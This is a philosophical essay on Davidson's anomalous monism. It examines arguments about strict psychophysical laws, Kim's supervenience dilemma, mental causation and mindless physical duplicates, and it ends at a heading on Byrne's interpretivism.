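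So Davidson thought that the interpreter must follow a principle of charity and look for an interpretation on which the speaker is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as far as she can judge. This leaves room for mistakes. The speaker may be wrong about the weather, but the interpreter can recognise this only if she already understands much of what he says about clouds, water and getting wet. Some philosophers prefer a weaker principle, on which she should minimise inexplicable error. She can then attribute to him any mistake that anyone with his evidence would have made. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* argues that even the weaker principle excludes a speaker who is mostly irrational.

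Davidson took this to be a fact about minds as well as about interpreters. On his view, nothing counts as having beliefs unless it is largely rational. One could object that a thoroughly irrational creature might have beliefs that nobody could discover. Davidson replied that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn". This is a substantial assumption, and much of the case against strict laws depends on something like it.

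### The argument from revision

Suppose Ruth picks up an umbrella on her way out. We might say she believes it will rain, but only if we also assume that she wants to stay dry and isn't just returning the umbrella to a friend. As with the man who says "yes" when asked about life on Mars, there is always a further mental condition to add. So we ascribe beliefs and desires together, choosing the set that makes the best overall sense of the person. If Ruth later does something that doesn't fit, we may revise any part of that set, including what we said about her last week.

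No such norm governs physical descriptions. A physicist working out a particle's charge doesn't have to consider whether it would be reasonable for the particle to have that charge. Davidson concluded that there can't be "tight connections" between the mental and the physical if each is to keep to "its proper source of evidence".

Davidson didn't think the bundling was enough by itself, since all systems of measurement involve something similar. Nor did he rely on the claim that several complete interpretations might fit a person equally well. He compared these to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which record the same temperatures in different ways and don't prevent strict laws in physics. So the argument has to rest on the role of rationality and the way it leads us to revise.

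Shagrir gives an example of such a revision in *Supervenience and Anomalism are Compatible*. At ten o'clock on a Sunday morning, one television channel is showing a football match and another is showing a baseball game. Mary sees Frank watching the football. She knows that he tends to watch football, and he has told her that he means to watch this match. She concludes that he would rather watch football than baseball, and goes out. When she returns at noon, Frank is watching the baseball. He tells her that he tricked her and had intended to watch it all along. Mary now decides that at ten he wanted to watch baseball. But if she had recorded his complete physical state at ten, nothing she learned at noon would give her reason to change that record.

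This shows a real difference between the two kinds of ascription, but it doesn't show that no strict law connects them. We would naturally say that Mary was wrong at ten. Perhaps, by a strict law that Mary doesn't know, everyone in Frank's physical state at that time wants to watch baseball. Her revision would then have made her view agree with the law.

More generally, we use rational norms to work out what people believe, whereas a law would relate physical states to beliefs. Simon Blackburn saw no reason why there couldn't be interesting laws between properties that we ascribe under quite different constraints. Davidson didn't claim to have proved such laws impossible, and his commentators have tried to supply the missing step.

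### Kim's reconstruction

In 1985 Jaegwon Kim suggested that mental and physical ascriptions have different constitutive principles, meaning principles that one has to follow to count as ascribing properties of that kind at all. For beliefs, these include principles of rationality. If Ruth believes p and believes that p entails q, then, according to Kim, we can't make sense of a possible world where she has both beliefs but doesn't believe q. So the rational principle is necessary, whereas the laws of physics could have been different. Now suppose that there are strict laws connecting these beliefs with the physical states P1 and P2:

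1. People believe p and believe that p entails q if and only if they are in P1.
2. People believe q if and only if they are in P2.
3. By a law of physics, anyone in P1 is also in P2.
4. So anyone who believes p and believes that p entails q also believes q.

A contingent law of physics would then explain a principle of rationality, which would seem to make that principle contingent too. Kim thought Davidson had to reject laws like 1 and 2 to avoid this.

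One problem is that the rational principle in 4 is itself strict, and Davidson denied that there are any strict laws about beliefs. People sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replacing the principle with a hedged but still necessary one: in every possible world, other things being equal, people who have the first two beliefs have the third. But this brings back the worry about a contingent law explaining a necessary principle.

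But it isn't clear that this is a conflict if 1 and 2 are ordinary laws of nature. If someone in a possible world is in P1 but not in P2, it follows only that 1 or 2 is false in that world. That is possible if 1 and 2 are contingent, and the rational principle can still be true there. There would be a conflict if 1 and 2 were metaphysically necessary, because the law of physics would then have to be necessary too.

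Even then, the argument needs connections that run both from physical states to beliefs and from beliefs to physical states. A duplicate of Ruth must share her beliefs if everyone in her physical state has them, but that connection runs only from physical states to beliefs. It allows people in other physical states to have the same beliefs, so we can't use it to derive a law of physics from a principle of rationality.

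Yoo gives a version of Kim's argument that applies to one-way laws. If such laws let us infer each of Ruth's beliefs from her physical state, we would be ascribing them without asking whether they made sense together. We might end up ascribing an incoherent jumble to her, which on Davidson's view is not a mind. Several critics, including Evan Tiffany and Brian McLaughlin, have replied that the laws might equally well happen to preserve the rational connections between beliefs. Someone who knew the circuits of a pocket calculator but no arithmetic could predict what it would display, and the predicted sums would still be right.

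This version may also prove too much. Kim himself pointed out that if the constraints on mental and physical ascriptions differ enough to exclude strict laws linking the two, they should also exclude rough ones. Yet Davidson accepted that rough psychophysical generalisations exist, and their existence would be hard to deny.

### Child on rationality without a rulebook

A defender of Davidson could say that the calculator is a poor comparison because arithmetic has definite rules, which engineers can build circuits to follow. William Child argues that rationality, by contrast, is uncodifiable, meaning that no fixed set of principles would let us deduce everything a person ought to think and do from a full description of their circumstances. Suppose Ruth believes p and believes that p entails q, and then discovers that q is false. She ought to give up one of her beliefs, but the principle that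 led her to expect q doesn't determine which. Child concludes that no strict psychophysical laws could settle what people believe.

The claim that rationality has no complete set of rules is controversial. Yoo mentions that people have already written down many such rules in decision theory, game theory and the theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. Child also stresses how much depends on context, but this is true of physical events such as a match lighting too. A complete statement of the conditions under which a struck match must light would be enormously long, yet Davidson thought that a strict law underlies the lighting.

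The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better explanation of why rationality might not be reducible to a set of rules, which Child leaves as a brute fact. We ought to take all our evidence into account, check our reasoning and consider everything relevant before acting, but we never have time to do all of this properly. If no fixed ranking determines which of these demands should give way, each principle of rationality can hold only other things being equal.

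Still, Child's argument is about what people ought to think, and a psychophysical law would be about what they do think. The encyclopedia makes this objection to John McDowell, who argues that our grasp of rationality always falls short of the ideal, but it seems to apply to Child too. Child could answer that on Davidson's view people mostly believe what they ought to, so if no strict rules govern what they ought to believe, none govern what they do believe. But if the match is only rough, strict laws could still govern what people do believe.

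It also isn't obvious why a physical pattern would need a rational rule behind it. Suppose Ruth and a complete duplicate of her both believe p and believe that p entails q. Both then discover that q is false, and Ruth gives up p. There may well be no principle of rationality that favours this over giving up the belief that p entails q. But we can't infer from this whether the duplicate might give up that belief instead.

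### Shagrir on open-ended interpretation

Shagrir tries to argue more directly from Mary's revision to the absence of laws. His first premise is that interpretation is open-ended. However much evidence an interpreter has, and however well she uses it, some other ascription is always consistent with that evidence. This is supposed to be true even of ideal interpreters, so it goes beyond the fact that people make mistakes.

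The second premise is about laws. The claim that everyone in the physical state Frank was in at ten wants to watch football is a law only if it holds for other possible people in that state. Shagrir adds that it must also survive further evidence about Frank. To test this, we hold fixed his physical state at ten and ask whether Mary should still say that he wanted to watch football, given the various things she might learn later. Because interpretation is open-ended, there is always some possible evidence that would lead her to say something else. So the claim fails the second test, and so does any other claim that links a physical state with a particular belief or desire.

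According to Shagrir, "Water is H2O" passes the test. Mary could deduce it from an ideal physics and enough evidence, and no later discovery consistent with both would make her retract it.

Shagrir argues that Mary couldn't anticipate all the evidence by using the same physics to work out at ten what Frank would do at noon, because there would always be a later time that she hadn't yet calculated. Also, a physical description of how Frank's body moves at noon doesn't tell her what he is saying or doing. She would have to interpret him to know that.

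The second premise is the doubtful one. It isn't clear why a law must survive changes in our evidence rather than just be true of all the cases it covers. Shagrir acknowledges that the premise will not satisfy anyone who thinks laws are objective features of the world. He also allows that there may be an objective fact about what Frank wanted at ten. But if there is, that fact could follow by strict law from Frank's physical state, and the possibility of revision would show only that Mary can never be certain of it.

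The argument is much stronger if there is no fact about what Frank wanted beyond what interpreters would say, because then there is no settled wish for a law to connect with his physical state. But that is a lot to accept, and Shagrir doesn't think open-endedness commits him to it. Another option is that what Frank does later partly determines what he wanted at ten, which is close to how Jane Heal reads Davidson. Frank's physical state at ten would then not settle his wish at ten. But a strict law could still link the wish to a longer stretch of Frank's physical history, so this option doesn't rule out strict psychophysical laws either.

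### Whether anything has strict laws

Another worry is that strict laws may be so rare that it means little to say there are none about beliefs. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that we can know that striking a match lit it while knowing that struck matches often fail to light. Davidson could agree and reply that a strict law in the vocabulary of physics covers the case, even if we don't know that law. But nobody seems able to state any strict law, and some philosophers of science, such as Nancy Cartwright and Jerry Fodor, doubt that science needs them.

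Davidson accepted that biology and geology lack strict laws. In later work he explained that their concepts pick out only the few factors that interest us from everything that contributes to an effect, whereas a completed physics would leave nothing out. He thought that concepts like belief are selective in the same way. If so, psychology lacks strict laws for the same reason as geology, and it is unclear what rationality adds to the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that rationality may explain why we continue to talk about beliefs. When we ask why Ruth raised her arm, we usually want to know her reason, which a full physical account of the movement wouldn't give us.

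A harder question for Davidson is whether even a finished physics would have laws without hedges. Quantum mechanics is not a problem for him, since strict laws can be about probabilities. Davidson argued that the concept of a physical object is the concept of something whose changes are governed by laws, and that we need a theory even to say what counts as a change. For example, steady motion in a straight line was a change for Aristotle but not for Newton. But the encyclopedia points out that this shows at most that there must be laws, and they could all be hedged. If they are, Davidson's second principle is false and his argument for monism fails. His third principle would still be true, but only because there would be no strict laws about anything.

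There may also be psychophysical laws that Davidson's arguments hardly touch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Robert Cummins calls instantiation laws, which connect a thing's structure with a property it has at the same time. The periodic table, for example, shows which arrangement of electrons goes with being iron. Louise Antony has suggested that beliefs could have laws like this, even if no law predicts how beliefs change. Davidson's considered view excludes such laws if they are strict. But these laws matter most for duplicates, and it seems odd to infer much from their not being strict. There is probably no strict law about which physical conditions make something a volcano, and nobody thinks that a complete duplicate of Etna might therefore fail to be one.

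## Whether supervenience implies the laws Davidson denied

Kim thought that Davidson could not hold both dependence and anomalism. If the mental supervenes only weakly on the physical, Davidson hasn't said that it depends on the physical in any interesting sense. If it supervenes strongly, there are exceptionless connections between physical and mental properties, and these look like the strict laws he denied. Davidson replied that he had meant the weak version. According to Shagrir, most who have answered Kim since then accept the strong version and deny that it leads to laws.

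### Deriving the law

For every physical property in the base, Ruth either has it or lacks it. Let P* be the single property of having all the ones she has and lacking all the ones she lacks. Davidson thought that people's beliefs depend partly on their surroundings and history, so the base has to cover those too, and anything with P* is a complete duplicate of Ruth. Let M be the belief that there is life on Mars. Kim's conclusion then follows like this:

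1. Mental properties strongly supervene on physical ones (assumption).
2. Any combination of physical properties by "and", "or" and "not", however long, is itself a physical property (assumption).
3. So P* is a physical property (from 2).
4. Ruth has both P* and M.
5. Anything with P*, in any possible world, has exactly the base properties that Ruth has, because P* settles every one of them.
6. So anything with P*, in any possible world, has M (from 1, 4 and 5).
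7. So, necessarily, whatever has P* has M.

The same reasoning gives a conditional like 7 for every mental property that anyone could have.

The second assumption is stronger than it looks. Yoo points out that Kim needs the lack of a physical property to be a physical property too. Suppose the base contained only the property of being electrically charged, and some other property belonged to all and only uncharged things. The other property would supervene on charge, but nothing in the base would guarantee it unless being uncharged also counted as physical. Kim reached 7 without using "or", but he used it to go further. If we join with "or" all the maximal physical properties that guarantee M, we get a property that, necessarily, all and only the believers have. He suggested that such two-way connections might let us reduce the mental to the physical.

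Davidson might reject the second assumption, because he preferred to talk about predicates, and no language that anyone could speak has a predicate with infinitely many clauses. But this wouldn't help him much. Even if P* is only a long list, nothing could match Ruth on the whole list and still lack her belief. Whether to call this truth a law remains open.

It certainly resembles one. It has no exceptions, and it needs no "other things being equal" clause because P* already includes every physical condition that could interfere. It would also allow predictions. If physics has the strict laws Davidson thought it had, and they aren't merely probabilistic, someone could in principle derive from the complete physical state of the world at breakfast that Ruth will have P* at noon. They could then use 7 to infer what she will believe. Kim's point was that, if the connections exist, strict laws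 do determine what people believe. He didn't suggest that anyone could build a useful science this way.

This problem might also undermine the argument for monism. Davidson argued that no strict law covers mental events as mental, so strict laws must cover them under some other description. But the route from breakfast to P* to M would connect physical causes, without exception, to a belief described as a belief. If that connection is a strict law, we no longer need to look for another description.

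Comparing whole worlds doesn't avoid the problem. Theodore Sider proved that strong global supervenience is equivalent to a claim like 7 in which P* describes a thing's place in its entire world. Kim also objected that global supervenience is too weak to express dependence. *In Defense of Global Supervenience* (Paull and Sider 1992) argues that his arguments are unsound. If this is right, a Davidsonian could use the global version to express dependence, but would still have to explain why the resulting conditionals are not laws.

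### Why the weak version seems too weak

Weak supervenience allows a world in which every particle is where it is in ours but no one has a mind. Kim concluded that weak supervenience does not establish that the mental depends on the physical, since the physical facts would not determine whether anyone has beliefs.

Content externalists hold that what people believe depends partly on their surroundings, so physical twins in different worlds should sometimes differ in belief because their surroundings differ. One might therefore welcome some of this freedom. Yoo replies that it is the wrong kind of freedom, because weak supervenience lets twins differ even when their surroundings are physically identical too.

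The weak version also doesn't seem to explain anything. Davidson never argued for supervenience, although he thought any acceptable theory of mind and body required it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation and Supervenience* suggests a reason he could have given. Ruth thinks it's raining and wants to stay dry, so we predict that she will open her umbrella. The laws of physics, applied to her body, predict the same event under a different description. The two kinds of prediction agree many times a day, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if beliefs were unrelated to physical states.

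Weak supervenience does little to remove the miracle. It applies only to physical duplicates in the same world, and ours may contain none. If it doesn't, we could redistribute everybody's beliefs at random without violating weak supervenience.

Davidson may not be able to accept weak supervenience while rejecting strong supervenience. If Moyer's recombination argument in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* works for beliefs, anyone who accepts weak supervenience in every metaphysically possible world must also accept strong supervenience. Davidson could reply that he meant his claim to cover fewer worlds, but he would then have to say which ones.

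### What Davidson meant by supervenience

Davidson's early statements sound fairly strong. In "The Material Mind" (1973) he wrote that physical characteristics in a sense "determine" psychological ones, but he explained this only as the claim that two events cannot agree in all their physical characteristics and differ in their psychological ones. He described supervenience similarly in his 1985 reply to Harry Lewis. In "Thinking Causes" (1993) he agreed with Kim that his own version was close to weak supervenience, and added that it did not entail laws connecting the mental with the physical.

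Davidson also said, in "Thinking Causes", that he used supervenience to show that anomalous monism was consistent. He claimed that supervenience in any form implies monism but doesn't imply that we can reduce the mental to the physical, either by definition or by law. So if supervenience without reduction is consistent, anomalous monism is too. This purpose is different from supplementing anomalous monism, which by itself may seem to say too little about how mental and physical properties are related, though Kim later called supervenience a "net addition" to the view, in 2003.

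We can see roughly why Davidson thought that supervenience implies monism. If some mental events had no physical properties, any two of them would be physically alike, since neither would have a physical property that the other lacked. Supervenience would then make them mentally alike, so a nonphysical mind could not have both a belief and a hope. The argument isn't quite a proof, because a dualist could say that the belief and the hope differ in their relations to physical things, and count that as a physical difference.

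Davidson used syntax and semantics to show that supervenience without reduction is consistent. A sentence's syntactic properties concern only which symbols it contains and how they are arranged, so two sentences with all the same syntactic properties are the same string of symbols. As long as the meanings stay fixed, either both are true or neither is, so truth supervenes on syntax. But Alfred Tarski had proved that, in a formal language rich enough for arithmetic, nobody can define truth in syntactic terms.

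This is a good example of supervenience without definability, but a weaker one of supervenience without exceptionless conditionals. If we keep the meanings fixed, every possible inscription spelled "7 + 5 = 12" is true. Every other true sentence of arithmetic also has its own conditional, from its complete spelling to its truth, and these conditionals are just like the ones Kim derived. Tarski ruled out a single formula that covers all the true sentences.

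We could avoid the conditionals by letting meanings vary between worlds. The same string might then be true in a world where people use "5" for five and false in one where they use it for six, so truth would supervene on syntax at most weakly. But this is because truth also depends on what the symbols mean. A physicalist can't explain weak psychophysical supervenience in the same way, because belief would then have to depend on something besides the physical.

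### Whether mental properties make a causal difference

Kim also thought that, on Davidson's version, someone could remove every mental property from the world without changing what causes what. Davidson replied in 1993 that supervenience, as he understood it, rules this out. His argument was short:

1. If two events differ mentally, they differ physically.
2. The physical properties of events matter to what they cause.
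3. So the mental properties of events matter to what they cause.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a thermometer is so reliable that its reading never differs without a difference in the room's temperature. The temperature affects whether the ice in a glass melts, but the reading doesn't help to melt it. The reading only indicates something that matters, and supervenience doesn't by itself give mental properties a bigger role than that. Shagrir notes that the difference-making here runs from the mental to the physical, whereas we usually take the dependence to run the other way.

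Weak supervenience raises a further problem. To find out whether Ruth's belief that it's raining made a difference, we ask whether she would have opened her umbrella without that belief. This is a question about another possible world, and weak supervenience allows a world where Ruth is physically the same and opens the umbrella but believes nothing. So Kim's complaint seems right about the weak version.

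The strong version rules out that world, as long as it covers enough worlds. If Ruth had lacked the belief, something physical would have been different. But the difference might not have been in anything that moved her arm, particularly if her past helps fix the belief. So even strong supervenience doesn't show that her belief mattered to what she did.

Cynthia and Graham Macdonald tried another defence. They argued that only instances of properties, not properties themselves, cause anything. The event that is an instance of Ruth's deciding is also an instance of some physical property, so it has whatever effects the physical event has. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this shows the event has effects, but not that its being a decision made any difference to those effects. The Macdonalds later accepted the point.

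According to Fischborn, philosophers increasingly think it is unfair to reject anomalous monism for making mental properties causally irrelevant. Perhaps they are right, since Davidson had an answer besides supervenience. He denied that events cause things in virtue of their properties. But if this answer works, he didn't need supervenience to give mental properties a causal role, and supervenience doesn't seem to give them one if the answer fails.

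### Imagined duplicates

Some of Davidson's remarks are hard to reconcile with the weak version. In 1987 he discussed his own Swampman and Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where people otherwise just like us live with a different substance in place of water. He agreed that the duplicates in these stories can differ from the originals in what they think, but insisted that there is "something different about them, even in the physical world", namely their causal histories.

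These duplicates are hypothetical, so it matters which world they are in. Weak supervenience requires a physical difference between them and the originals only if we imagine them in the same world, rather than in other possible worlds. But then, Shagrir argues, the link between P* and M holds for imagined people as well as real ones, and it is hard to see why it isn't a law.

Davidson seems to have made the remark to defend supervenience against an apparent counterexample, though he could have just been pointing out that the stories stipulate different histories, without relying on any general principle. If he had meant only weak supervenience, he would have had nothing to defend, because a pair of thinkers in different worlds doesn't threaten it.

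Davidson may not have had one settled view of supervenience. Shagrir isn't sure that everything Davidson wrote about it forms a coherent notion. A version that gives Davidson the dependence he claimed probably has to be strong supervenience, and he then needs some way to resist the step from it to the laws he denied.

### Too specific to be a law

William Child accepts that strong supervenience gives us conditionals from P* to M, but he thinks they lack the generality Davidson's argument was about. P* is so detailed that probably nothing besides Ruth has ever had it. When we find that a few pieces of copper conduct electricity, we have reason to expect that other pieces will. But when we find that Ruth, with her P*, believes that there is life on Mars, we learn nothing about anyone who differs from her by even one electron. Davidson had said that instances support a lawlike statement, and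 here there are no further instances for the first one to support.

The arithmetic example supports Child. Nobody would say that a law connects the spelling of "7 + 5 = 12" with its truth. Mount Etna also has a maximal physical property, and whatever has that property must be a volcano. If this were enough for a strict law, geology would have strict laws, and Davidson thought it had none. So Kim's derivation may produce "laws" too easily to refute Davidson.

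But Davidson's strict physical laws are also extremely specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1999 explanation that such a law specifies what follows whenever there is a certain distribution of forces and matter in a region of a certain size. To cover someone's action, the region has to be much larger than the person, and such a distribution may never occur twice. If a strict law needs several instances, physics may not have any strict laws either. Davidson's argument for monism would then fail, because it needs strict laws to cover causes and effects.

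Child can answer that the physical case is different because the same equations apply to every distribution. Observations of one system are evidence for the equations, which we can then apply to the next system. Supervenience gives us no equation for deriving beliefs from physical states. This seems to be what Child means when he denies that the conditionals form a fixed system from which we could deduce the beliefs of someone in new circumstances.

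That reply is better, but it works only if there is no general rule behind the conditionals. Supervenience doesn't settle whether there is one. Child thinks there isn't, because he holds that no set of principles captures rationality, but that claim is controversial.

We can also make the conditionals less specific. Ruth would presumably still believe in life on Mars if one electron in her toenail had been elsewhere. If so, having P* or any state that differs from it only in that electron's position is also enough for M. If we keep adding states that differ from P* in ways that don't matter, we get a property that many possible people have, and perhaps some actual ones. Child could reply that we have no general way to tell which details don't matter, since almost anything might matter in some context, but this again assumes there is no rule.

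Even if Child is right, anomalism is a more modest thesis than it first seemed. The physical facts about Ruth necessitate every belief she has, and Davidson can deny only that these necessary connections form a system anyone could use for new cases. If 7 is true, her complete duplicate believes that there is life on Mars, whether or not 7 is a law.

### Unknown laws and hedged supervenience

The Macdonalds were willing to call the conditionals strict laws. They argued that this is consistent with anomalism because nobody can currently state the laws, so nobody can use them to predict or explain mental events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this turns anomalism into a claim about what we know. That claim is too weak for Davidson's argument for monism. If there is an undiscovered strict law about decisions, it might cover Ruth's decision as a decision, and we couldn't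 conclude that the decision also has a physical description.

The encyclopedia suggests that a hedged kind of supervenience might work better. On this view, physically alike things are mentally alike, other things being equal. This would give a physical explanation of why Ruth has her beliefs, but the explanation would allow exceptions.

It isn't clear what the "other things" could be. "Struck matches light" needs a hedge because a match may be wet, but P* already includes everything physical about Ruth, her surroundings and her past. If her complete duplicate lacked her belief, either something non-physical would have made the difference or nothing would have. Neither option is attractive to Davidson, and both contradict his original statement that no two events can be physically alike and mentally different. A hedge makes more sense if the base leaves something out, such as the speaker's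 history, but then the thesis no longer concerns complete duplicates.

### Supervenience from one standpoint

Shagrir's own solution is to treat supervenience as a thesis about how interpreters ascribe mental states. He relativises it to a standpoint, which consists of an interpreter, a time and her situation, including her available evidence. Within one standpoint, supervenience is strong. If Mary says at ten that Frank wants to watch football, she has to say the same of any possible person physically just like him. But if she changes her mind about Frank at noon, she changes her mind about all his duplicates too, without having to revise anything she said about their physical state.

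So from each standpoint a conditional links Frank's P* with a particular wish, but the conditional at ten differs from the one at noon. Shagrir requires a law to still hold when the standpoint changes. These conditionals don't, so they aren't laws, and supervenience and anomalism are compatible.

He considers the objection that this is not dependence, since what Mary says about Frank's wish at ten changes while Frank's physical state at ten stays the same. He answers that something physical does change, because the world in which Mary judges him at noon contains things that hadn't happened at ten. That invites a further objection. Let P+ be Frank's entire physical history, past, present and future. If the mental facts about him strongly supervene on P+, Kim can repeat his derivation with P+ in place of P*.

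Shagrir doesn't deny that beliefs and wishes may supervene on P+ in some sense. He repeats that Mary could never calculate Frank's whole future or infer his words and actions from his movements, but Kim never claimed that anyone could. If what Frank says and does also supervenes on the physical, P+ determines that too, even if Mary can't work it out.

The proposal has a more basic difficulty. Shagrir allows that there is an objective fact about what Frank wanted at ten. We can then ask whether someone with the same P* could have wanted something else, and this isn't a question about Mary. If nobody could, Kim's conditional is true and Mary was wrong about which wish it mentions. Otherwise, complete duplicates can differ mentally. The proposal avoids this choice only if there is no objective fact about what Frank wanted, and Shagrir doesn't want to rely on that.

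The proposal also implies less about duplicates than Davidson's original thesis seemed to, because it requires Mary to treat Frank and his duplicates alike without settling whether they have minds. Shagrir points out that she might even decide later that Frank had no mental states at all. Supervenience would then require her to say the same about his duplicates.

### What remains of the dilemma

McLaughlin (2015), in *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, argues that Kim's problem affects anomalous monism itself, not only what Davidson wrote about supervenience. He concludes that the dilemma is a false one, but that a related dilemma still seems to be a serious, unresolved difficulty for the doctrine.

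Child's reply suggests one way Kim's dilemma could be false, since a conditional can be necessary without being a law. But a difficulty could remain, because if no law explains why whatever has P* has M, either something else explains it or nothing does.

If nothing explains why P* is sufficient for Ruth's belief, there is a separate unexplained necessity for every possible believer, and this hardly seems to count as dependence. If something does explain it, the explanation will probably apply to more than one person. Perhaps believing that there is life on Mars is having a state with certain causes and effects, and P* ensures that Ruth has such a state. We would then have a general account of which physical states are sufficient for which beliefs, and Davidson would have to show that it yields no strict laws.

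His best answer may be to appeal to interpretation. A fully informed interpreter would have the same evidence about Ruth and her complete duplicate, and so no reason to say that only one of them believes in life on Mars. The interpreter can treat them alike without a formula for deriving beliefs from physical states, just as a judge can decide identical cases alike without a complete code of rules.

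But treating identical cases alike isn't enough for strong supervenience. Two judges could each be consistent and still reach opposite verdicts. Likewise, interpreters in one world might ascribe beliefs to everyone with P* while those in another ascribe none. To rule this out, Davidson needs the evidence to require a particular verdict. He could say that it does, because under the principle of charity an interpreter must find a speaker like Ruth largely rational, and she can't do that without ascribing beliefs to her. This shows more convincingly that the duplicate has some beliefs than that it has exactly Ruth's, since Davidson allowed that several complete interpretations might fit a speaker equally well.

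## Whether the laws of nature rule out duplicates without beliefs

Most philosophers think that the actual laws of nature rule out a complete physical duplicate of Ruth without a mind, even if such a duplicate could exist under other laws. The usual reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in discussing zombies, is that the duplicate would violate psychophysical laws. If there is a law that anything in Ruth's physical state has beliefs, a duplicate without beliefs would break it.

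Davidson can't say that a mindless duplicate of Ruth would break strict psychophysical laws, because he thought there were none. He also said he had meant only weak supervenience, which compares things within a single world. Together, these views seem to imply that such a duplicate is consistent with the laws of nature.

### The argument from Davidson's principles

Davidson didn't give the following argument. It is a reconstruction from claims that he made or would probably have accepted:

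1. A world is nomologically possible if it breaks no actual strict law.
2. All strict laws are physical laws.
3. A world physically just like ours breaks no physical law.
4. Weak supervenience does not require a world physically just like ours to contain beliefs.
5. So a complete duplicate of Ruth that has no beliefs is nomologically possible.

The phrase "physically just like ours" in 3 is ambiguous. Roche (2016), in *Physicalism and Supervenience*, points out that philosophers usually define a physical duplicate of our world as one with the same basic physical laws and the same physical properties and relations in the same places. On this definition, 3 is trivially true. The argument needs this stricter kind of duplicate rather than the looser kind Roche also describes, which matches our world in its particular physical facts but may have different laws.

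Davidson's monism doesn't block the conclusion, even if Ruth's coming to believe that there is life on Mars is a physical event that also occurs in the duplicate's world. Davidson thought that an event is mental because it has a mental description. The explosion that destroyed the bridge, for example, could have occurred in a world where nobody found it newsworthy. Similarly, monism allows the event that is Ruth's coming to believe something to occur in a world where it isn't a case of believing anything.

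However, 5 doesn't follow from 4 alone. Weak supervenience doesn't exclude the mindless duplicate, but something else might. For example, no law of nature forbids two perfect spheres with the same volume and different surface areas, but such spheres are not nomologically possible because they are not possible at all. So the argument also needs the premise that a mindless world physically like ours is metaphysically possible. If Moyer's recombination argument works for beliefs, it gives anyone who accepts weak supervenience in every metaphysically possible world a reason to deny that premise.

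Davidson didn't say that the mindless world was possible in this sense, but he gave no clear reason why it wouldn't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains weak supervenience by saying that the same physical properties might go with other mental properties, or none, if the past or the laws had been different. But a complete duplicate has the same past as Ruth, and if all strict laws are physical, its world has the same strict laws as ours, so it is hard to say what would explain its lack of beliefs.

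### Counting laws that have exceptions

One response rejects 1 and counts hedged laws among the laws of nature. Davidson accepted that there are hedged psychophysical laws, and in 1993 he used them to defend the role of beliefs in explanation. For example, it might be a law that, other things being equal, anyone whose brain is in condition B believes that it is raining. If nobody in the duplicate's world believes anything, every case of B in that world is an exception. A hedge can't plausibly cover all of them, so the law seems to be false there, and the world is not nomologically possible.

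But weak supervenience permits a world physically just like ours in which everyone has their usual beliefs except Ruth, who has none, provided nothing else in that world is physically identical to her. The generalisation about B then has one more exception among billions of cases, and hedged laws can hold despite exceptions.

One could reply that a hedged law allows an exception only if something interfered. Air resistance makes feathers fall slowly, but nothing interfered with Ruth. This is a good reply, but it makes the law much stronger. Since P* includes everything physical that could interfere, everyone with P* must have her beliefs in every world with our laws, unless something non-physical interferes.

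Davidson could accept this and say, as Child does, that a connection between P* and a belief is too specific to be a strict law. That may be his best use of hedged laws. But it would give him strong supervenience across the nomologically possible worlds, which is more than the weak version he claimed.

He would also have to say where the hedged laws come from. Roche thinks that physicalists should treat them like the laws of biology, which don't "float free" of physics. On this view, the basic physical laws, perhaps together with the particular physical facts, determine all the other laws. Roche derives a surprising consequence about what he calls minimal physical duplicates of our world, which contain nothing beyond what is needed to match it physically, and so no ghosts or ectoplasm:

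1. A minimal physical duplicate of our world has our basic physical laws (by definition).
2. If physicalism is true, it also has all our non-basic laws.
3. So, if physicalism is true, it has all our laws and is nomologically possible.

For a physicalist, then, any metaphysically possible minimal physical duplicate of our world is also nomologically possible. If a mindless duplicate could exist at all, it could exist under our laws of nature.

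This makes the appeal to hedged laws less useful than it looked. If the physical facts and laws determine the hedged psychophysical laws, then whatever explains how they do so also explains why the duplicate has beliefs, and we need that explanation. If the physical facts and laws don't determine them, the psychophysical laws are additional to physics, much as they are for a dualist.

### Ruling out the duplicate without a law

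Another response is that supervenience is metaphysically necessary, so no law is needed to rule out the duplicate. Physicalists generally take this view. Davidson could take it only by replacing weak supervenience with strong supervenience, and he would then face Kim's objection that strong supervenience leads to strict laws.

The necessity also seems to need an explanation. In *Supercalifragilisticexpialidocious*, a review of a collection of essays on supervenience, Melnyk (1999) points out that even strong supervenience doesn't explain it, since the link between a physical state and a mental state could be a brute fact.

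Melnyk argues that brute links wouldn't be enough for physicalism, even if they held necessarily. A dualist who thinks that brain states cause soul states doesn't have to conclude that soul states are physical. It isn't clear why replacing the causal link with a stronger, unexplained one would make them physical.

He also asks what kind of necessity this could be. Let P be a complete physical description of our world, L its laws of physics and M a complete description of its mental facts. The physicalist holds that, necessarily, if P and L are true, then M is true. But P and L contain only physical terms and M contains mental ones, so asserting P and L while denying M is not a formal contradiction. It also doesn't seem that we could know the conditional just by understanding the words. Calling it metaphysically necessary doesn't help much until someone explains what makes a world with P and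 L but without M impossible.

According to functionalism, believing there is life on Mars is being in some state with a certain causal role. If one of Ruth's physical states has this role, Melnyk says, it will have the same role wherever the actual laws of physics hold. Ruth's duplicate is in the same state under the same physical laws, so it would also have the belief, with no separate psychophysical law involved.

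The explanation depends on keeping the physical laws the same. Roche contrasts being a mousetrap with being at least 2,722 feet tall, as one skyscraper in Dubai is. A physical copy of the skyscraper would still be that tall in a world with different physical laws. But a physical copy of a mousetrap might not be a mousetrap there, because the laws might prevent it from ever catching a mouse. If functionalism is true, a physical copy of a belief might likewise not be a belief there.

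Davidson is unlikely to have wanted this explanation. Melnyk argues that it makes the mental reducible to the physical in an important sense, because physical premises, together with truths about which functional property each mental property is, would completely explain mental laws. Davidson thought that the role of rationality in ascribing beliefs prevented any such reduction.

### Byrne's argument from interpretivism

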